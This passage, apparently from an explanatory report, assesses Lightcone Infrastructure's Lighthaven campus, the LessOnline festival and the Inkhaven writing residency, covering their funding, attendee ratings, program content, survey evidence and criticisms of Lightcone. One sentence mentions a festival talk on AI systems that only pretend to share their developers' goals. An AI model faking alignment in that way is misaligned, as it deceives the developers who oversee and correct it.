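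Lightcone may now have another source of income. In the summer of 2026, Habryka launched a platform that helps donors find projects and share the cost of funding them. He wrote in *Lightcone Commons* (2026) that Lightcone would charge a 3% fee on grants, and that he expected $15 million to $25 million in grants in the first round. That would earn Lightcone $450,000 to $750,000, more than the campus gap in 2025. Habryka hoped to hold a similar round every three months, which would bring in $1.8 million to $3 million a year.

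Lightcone could not spend all of this on Lighthaven or LessWrong, because the fee also has to pay for checking grants, writing contracts and sending out the money. Lightcone Commons' *The commons without the tragedy* reports that the first round's grants are now final, but Lightcone's earnings depend on how much the funders gave and how large a discount the biggest funders received. Habryka had named Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz among the biggest funders of that round. Fees on Moskovitz's grants would give Lightcone some income from a donor whose foundation no longer supports it directly. But if Tallinn gave less, Lightcone could now lose fees as well as grants.

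## What the festival is said to do for writers, readers and AI safety researchers

Donors still covered part of Lighthaven's costs in 2025, so the case for the campus depends on what people do there as well as what they pay. In Lightcone Infrastructure's December 2024 fundraising post, Habryka explained how he thought the campus worked.

Habryka explains that at most conferences people talk in hallways, where they have to stand and a group can grow to more than twenty. Lighthaven has many nooks, indoors and outdoors, that comfortably fit at most about eight people, so bigger groups tend to split up. He wanted conversations of two to six people, with some privacy, in a place where visitors could still easily find whoever they were looking for. Many of these ideas came from the architect Christopher Alexander, whose book *A Pattern Language* describes designs for shared spaces.

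Habryka also wanted some visitors to stay. He imagined weekend guests, fellows who come for several weeks, visiting fellows who come for several months, and researchers and organizations that stay for years, with some people from each group going on to join the next. He compared the visitors to a river and the people who stay to the sediment that forms its shore. In December 2024, Lighthaven mostly had weekend guests and program fellows, plus six people it supported long term.

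Many people discover the rationalist community through a popular post or book. Habryka thinks a reader usually needs three to four years of meeting people and talking through the ideas to become an active contributor, if they ever do. New contributors' writing then attracts more readers. He therefore expected much of Lighthaven's value to show up as better research and writing, on LessWrong and elsewhere.

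Habryka gave a good example of a conversation leading to writing. The blogger Gwern wrote *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World*, a widely read 2022 story about an AI disaster, at a Lightcone retreat, partly because other guests found it hard to picture AI becoming powerful very suddenly. But that retreat took place before Lightcone bought the hotel, and LessOnline is now roughly ten times as big as Lightcone's private retreats.

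All of this is a theory about the campus, and Lightcone has claimed much less for LessOnline. The festival's organizers promised readers a chance to share ideas and talk to bloggers they read. Visitors could also meet long-term residents at the 2024 festival, where two of the six, Gene Smith and John Wentworth, led sessions. But nobody at Lightcone seems to have said that the festival led anyone to become a long-term resident or a regular LessWrong author.

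### What attendees thought of it

According to Lightcone Infrastructure, the 360 people who filled out the feedback form in 2025 gave the festival an average rating of 8.5 out of 10 and the venue 9.1. The festival's net promoter score was 37. This means that when people were asked how likely they were to recommend it, on a scale from 0 to 10, the percentage who answered 9 or 10 was 37 points higher than the percentage who answered 6 or less.

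The average rating was 8.7 in 2024, so the festival grew without losing much of its appeal. If 600 people came in 2025, about 240 didn't reply, and they may have been less enthusiastic. But even if they had all given it a 7, the average would still have been 7.9.

The ratings can't show whether anyone found a collaborator, wrote something better or changed their mind. In 2024, the favorite activity people most often named was a dance party (*LessOnline 2025*), which has little to do with Habryka's theory.

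The written comments are more useful, and they are mixed. One person said LessOnline was the only conference where they had talked to strangers and come away with a possible lasting connection. Another found it hard to break into conversations, and a third had fewer good conversations than expected. Small private groups may be pleasant for their members but awkward for newcomers. nomagicpill regretted relying on chance conversations at the 2025 festival because it took too long to find a subject both people cared about. By 2026 the festival had a social app with a built-in language model to help people find each other, and nomagicpill thought it worked well.

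### How much of the program is about AI safety

LessOnline's 2024 schedule has roughly 150 entries, including meals and games. Judging by their titles, about a dozen (around 8%) concern AI risk or AI safety research, and around twenty concern writing, editing or finding an audience. The rest include sessions on gene therapy, housing policy and deadlifts, as well as a Catholic Mass.

Well-known people led several of the AI sessions. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, gave a talk on AI systems that only pretend to share their developers' goals, and took questions the next day. Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, also gave a talk and held a question session. Jesse Hoogland introduced singular learning theory, a mathematical approach to understanding how neural networks learn, and Robert Miles showed a new video. Another session was on why it is irrational to worry about AI doom.

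The titles may understate how useful the festival was for researchers, who could also talk between sessions. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organization Redwood Research, led sessions on song lyrics and quantum chemistry, and Hubinger also ran a party game. A student could have met either of them without going to a talk on AI. Still, LessOnline's program offered more to someone who wanted to write a better blog than to someone looking for technical feedback on alignment research.

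AI seems to have been more prominent in conversation. In *Notes from LessOnline 2025* (2025), a biologist who had just finished a PhD at Harvard guesses that 80% of the people there worked in software, and that 80% of those worked on AI. That would be almost two thirds of everyone at the festival, though not necessarily working on AI safety. In 2026, nomagicpill found that AI discussions were never more than five feet away, and saw employees of leading AI companies talking over dinner with startup and hedge fund founders.

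### What some attendees did afterward

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote the best-known account, *Guess I’m A Rationalist Now*, a week after the 2025 festival. Aaronson spends part of his time on AI alignment and used the weekend partly for research meetings with colleagues. He expected to remember the all-day conversation across the campus most. Getting from one building to another could take him hours, because people kept recognizing his name tag and asking questions. At the opening session, the organizers had told everyone to skip as many sessions as possible and talk in small groups instead, partly because the session rooms were too small.

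In a 2025 post, Habryka says, half-jokingly, that the festival made Aaronson decide he was a rationalist. But Aaronson says all his beliefs stayed the same. He had known many of the people there for years and had been to the first LessOnline, and he says progress in AI, not the festival, changed his mind about the community's focus on AI. He did benefit from the research meetings, but they were with people he already worked with. Strangers also had an easy reason to approach him, which they don't have with most attendees.

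A session at the 2026 festival persuaded nomagicpill to give $500 to the campaign of Alex Bores, a New York politician who has worked on AI regulation. In *How was Less Online for you*, an attendee at the first festival says they learned about AI safety work that was exciting and gave them some hope, but doesn't say what the work was or whether anything came of it.

The account that best fits Habryka's theory comes from a donor who commented on Lightcone Infrastructure's 2025 post. The donor had an idea in one of Lighthaven's nooks and developed it with friends in another room. After somebody talked the donor into discussing it on a podcast, they wrote it up as their first LessWrong post, and later gave talks based on it at LessOnline, Manifest and another conference. The campus therefore helped turn a reader into a writer, much as Habryka had hoped, but LessOnline's only part was to provide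 an audience after the post was written.

These accounts show that the festival can be useful, but not how often it is. The people who write about it are mostly bloggers who had something to say, and someone who spent the weekend failing to join conversations is less likely to publish an essay about it.

### What Inkhaven added to LessWrong

Lightcone has better numbers for Inkhaven. Lightcone Infrastructure counted 748 posts on LessWrong in November 2025, the month of the residency:

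| LessWrong posts in November 2025 | Inkhaven writers | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Number of posts | 212 | 536 |
| Average karma | 50 | 27.8 |
| Posts among the month's top 20 | 11 | 9 |

Inkhaven writers produced 28% of the posts and more than half of the top 20. Their posts were about three times as likely as others to reach the top 20 (5.2% compared with 1.7%), though Habryka said they were about twice as likely.

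Some of this difference comes from who was at Inkhaven. Lightcone had gathered people who already wanted to write and could spend a month on it, and some of them probably had readers before they came. Forty-one people posting daily for thirty days would also write about 1,230 posts, so only about one in six appeared on LessWrong. If they chose their best work for LessWrong, or the work that suited it best, the posts there would look better on average than the program's full output.

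The duty to post daily almost certainly increased the number of posts, at least for that month. To find out how much the residency changed people's writing, Lightcone would have to compare what the same writers published in the months before and after. It would also help to know whether they would have published the posts on their own blogs anyway. Karma measures what LessWrong's users liked, which isn't always what they learned from. One reader found the site livelier that month, with a wider range of subjects and more of the interesting discussion in full posts.

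Lightcone doesn't seem to have made a similar count for LessOnline. Ticket discounts in 2024 depended on LessWrong karma, so Lightcone can probably match many buyers to their accounts. It could then check how many wrote a first post in the following year and compare them with similar users who didn't attend. This wouldn't prove that the festival causes people to write more, because ticket buyers may already be planning to, but it would be better evidence than an average rating.

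### The evidence for bigger effects

The strongest evidence that Lightcone's work influences AI safety researchers comes from two Open Philanthropy surveys that predate the festival. Open Philanthropy asked people it thought were doing promising work on AI safety and other global risks what had helped them get involved or do better work. About 200 people replied in 2020 and about 350 in 2023.

Using the 2020 survey, Open Philanthropy estimated that LessWrong cost $46 per unit of impact, compared with $88 for the career advice group 80,000 Hours and $273 for CFAR's workshops. In 2023, about 40 people named LessWrong among their most important influences, not counting Yudkowsky's writing, and about 15 named Lightcone's other work.

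Eli Rose of Open Philanthropy thinks the surveys are good evidence of LessWrong's influence on people's careers, but he points out that they mostly reached people who had benefited and probably missed much of the harm. The surveys provide no evidence about LessOnline or a finished Lighthaven, because the second one covered the period up to early 2023. The closest evidence for a festival is that about 70 people named the EA Global conferences. Those conferences focus more on careers than LessOnline does, but the result suggests that a few days at a conference can matter to people in this field.

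Habryka's claims about Lighthaven itself are guesses. In December 2025 he estimated that 1% of the 1,000 most important conversations in the Bay Area that year, or ten conversations, had happened during events at Lighthaven. He didn't name any of them or say what made them important. One supporter he quotes was 70% confident that people would someday talk about Lighthaven as they do about Bell Labs, the research laboratory where the transistor was invented. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says he has never seen a better event venue, and thinks its design does a lot to make conferences there valuable. Mowshowitz knows the campus well, but he sits on the board of CFAR and acknowledges the conflict of interest.

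In December 2024 Habryka said it would take another two to three years to know whether Lighthaven had improved LessWrong and other public discussion. Two years have only just passed, and Lightcone doesn't appear to have published an assessment. A year ago Habryka thought LessWrong had produced plenty of good work in 2025, but little new evidence that would convince a skeptic. Traffic had risen a lot, but AI agents inflated the figures and chatbots were sending the site many of its new readers, so it is hard to credit the campus with the increase.

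His own theory suggests it is too early to judge the festival. If a reader needs three to four years of in-person contact to become a contributor, someone who first met the community at LessOnline in 2024 would become one between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

### Objections to Lighthaven as a hub

Mikhail Samin, an Inkhaven resident, made one of the harshest criticisms in *Reasons against donating to Lightcone Infrastructure* (2025), objecting that Lighthaven had hosted an event with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, as a speaker. Samin also reported that Habryka would let AI companies recruit there for work on more powerful systems, perhaps at a higher price. Some of Samin's friends regretted their donations when they heard this, because they had thought they were supporting a place that helps protect humanity.

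Habryka replied that the point was to charge AI companies more, perhaps three or four times the usual cost or higher, and that at a high enough price a company would almost certainly lose more than it gained. This argument is weak because a company that expected to lose from the deal would go elsewhere. A more convincing argument would be that Lightcone could do more good with the money than the event would do harm. Even then, donors could reasonably want to know about the policy before they give.

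Samin's other complaint was about trust. Samin had told Habryka about another group's plans, hoping the two would cooperate, and later asked him not to use the information against that group. Habryka refused, saying that he would usually keep sensitive information to himself, but that this request went far beyond ordinary confidentiality and Samin should have asked before telling him. Several commenters agreed with him. The post scored −60 and Habryka's reply scored 56, but the voters were users of Lightcone's own website.

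This matters for the campus because the nooks are only useful if people speak freely in them. One commenter who read the exchange became slightly more wary of talking in front of Habryka. In a later version of the post, *Sharing information about Lightcone Infrastructure*, Samin reports being banned from Lighthaven and put on a list that Lightcone shares with outside organizers. A ban from Lighthaven is more serious than a ban from an ordinary hotel because it can shut someone out of many of the community's events, which gives Lightcone a lot of power over who takes part.

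Other critics doubt that bringing this community together does much good. The former $100,000 donor who was unenthusiastic about conferences told Habryka that Lightcone makes other people much more effective, but that there were few people they wanted it to help. Habryka had closed the Lightcone Offices for much the same reason. He thinks Lighthaven is more selective about whom it supports and more open to outsiders. That is a reasonable answer for the long-term residents, whom Lightcone chooses, but anyone can buy a ticket to LessOnline, including employees of the AI companies that Lightcone worries about.

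Lighthaven's guests have also hurt its reputation. In June 2024 The Guardian reported that events there, including Manifest, had given a platform to people it linked to scientific racism. Manifold chooses the speakers for Manifest, but Lightcone hosts it and sells joint tickets with LessOnline, so outsiders are unlikely to see the two festivals as separate. Aaronson says the closest thing to right-wing politics he saw at LessOnline in 2025 was a session on how moderate Democrats could win. His account is some evidence of the general mood, but he was a sympathetic guest and many sessions ran at once, so he could have missed others that were further right.

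In *Public hands*, the artist Cassie Thornton (2026) describes feeling unwelcome at a different Lighthaven event about the danger of AI. When the moderator asked who was skeptical of the risk, Thornton and a friend raised their hands, and the organizers sent them to another room with one of the panelists. Thornton saw this as a way to keep skeptics out of the main discussion, though it may have been meant as a chance to talk. LessOnline at least let a skeptic lead a session in 2024.

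One critic of Lightcone, commenting on its 2025 fundraiser, would gladly donate to Lighthaven alone and wished Lightcone would split into separate organizations. They thought LessWrong's voting system encourages groupthink, and that the site takes good writing away from independent blogs, where it would have more influence. On this view, more posts on LessWrong could be a bad sign, and Inkhaven's numbers would count against it. LessOnline would look better, because it brings in readers for writers from many blogs.
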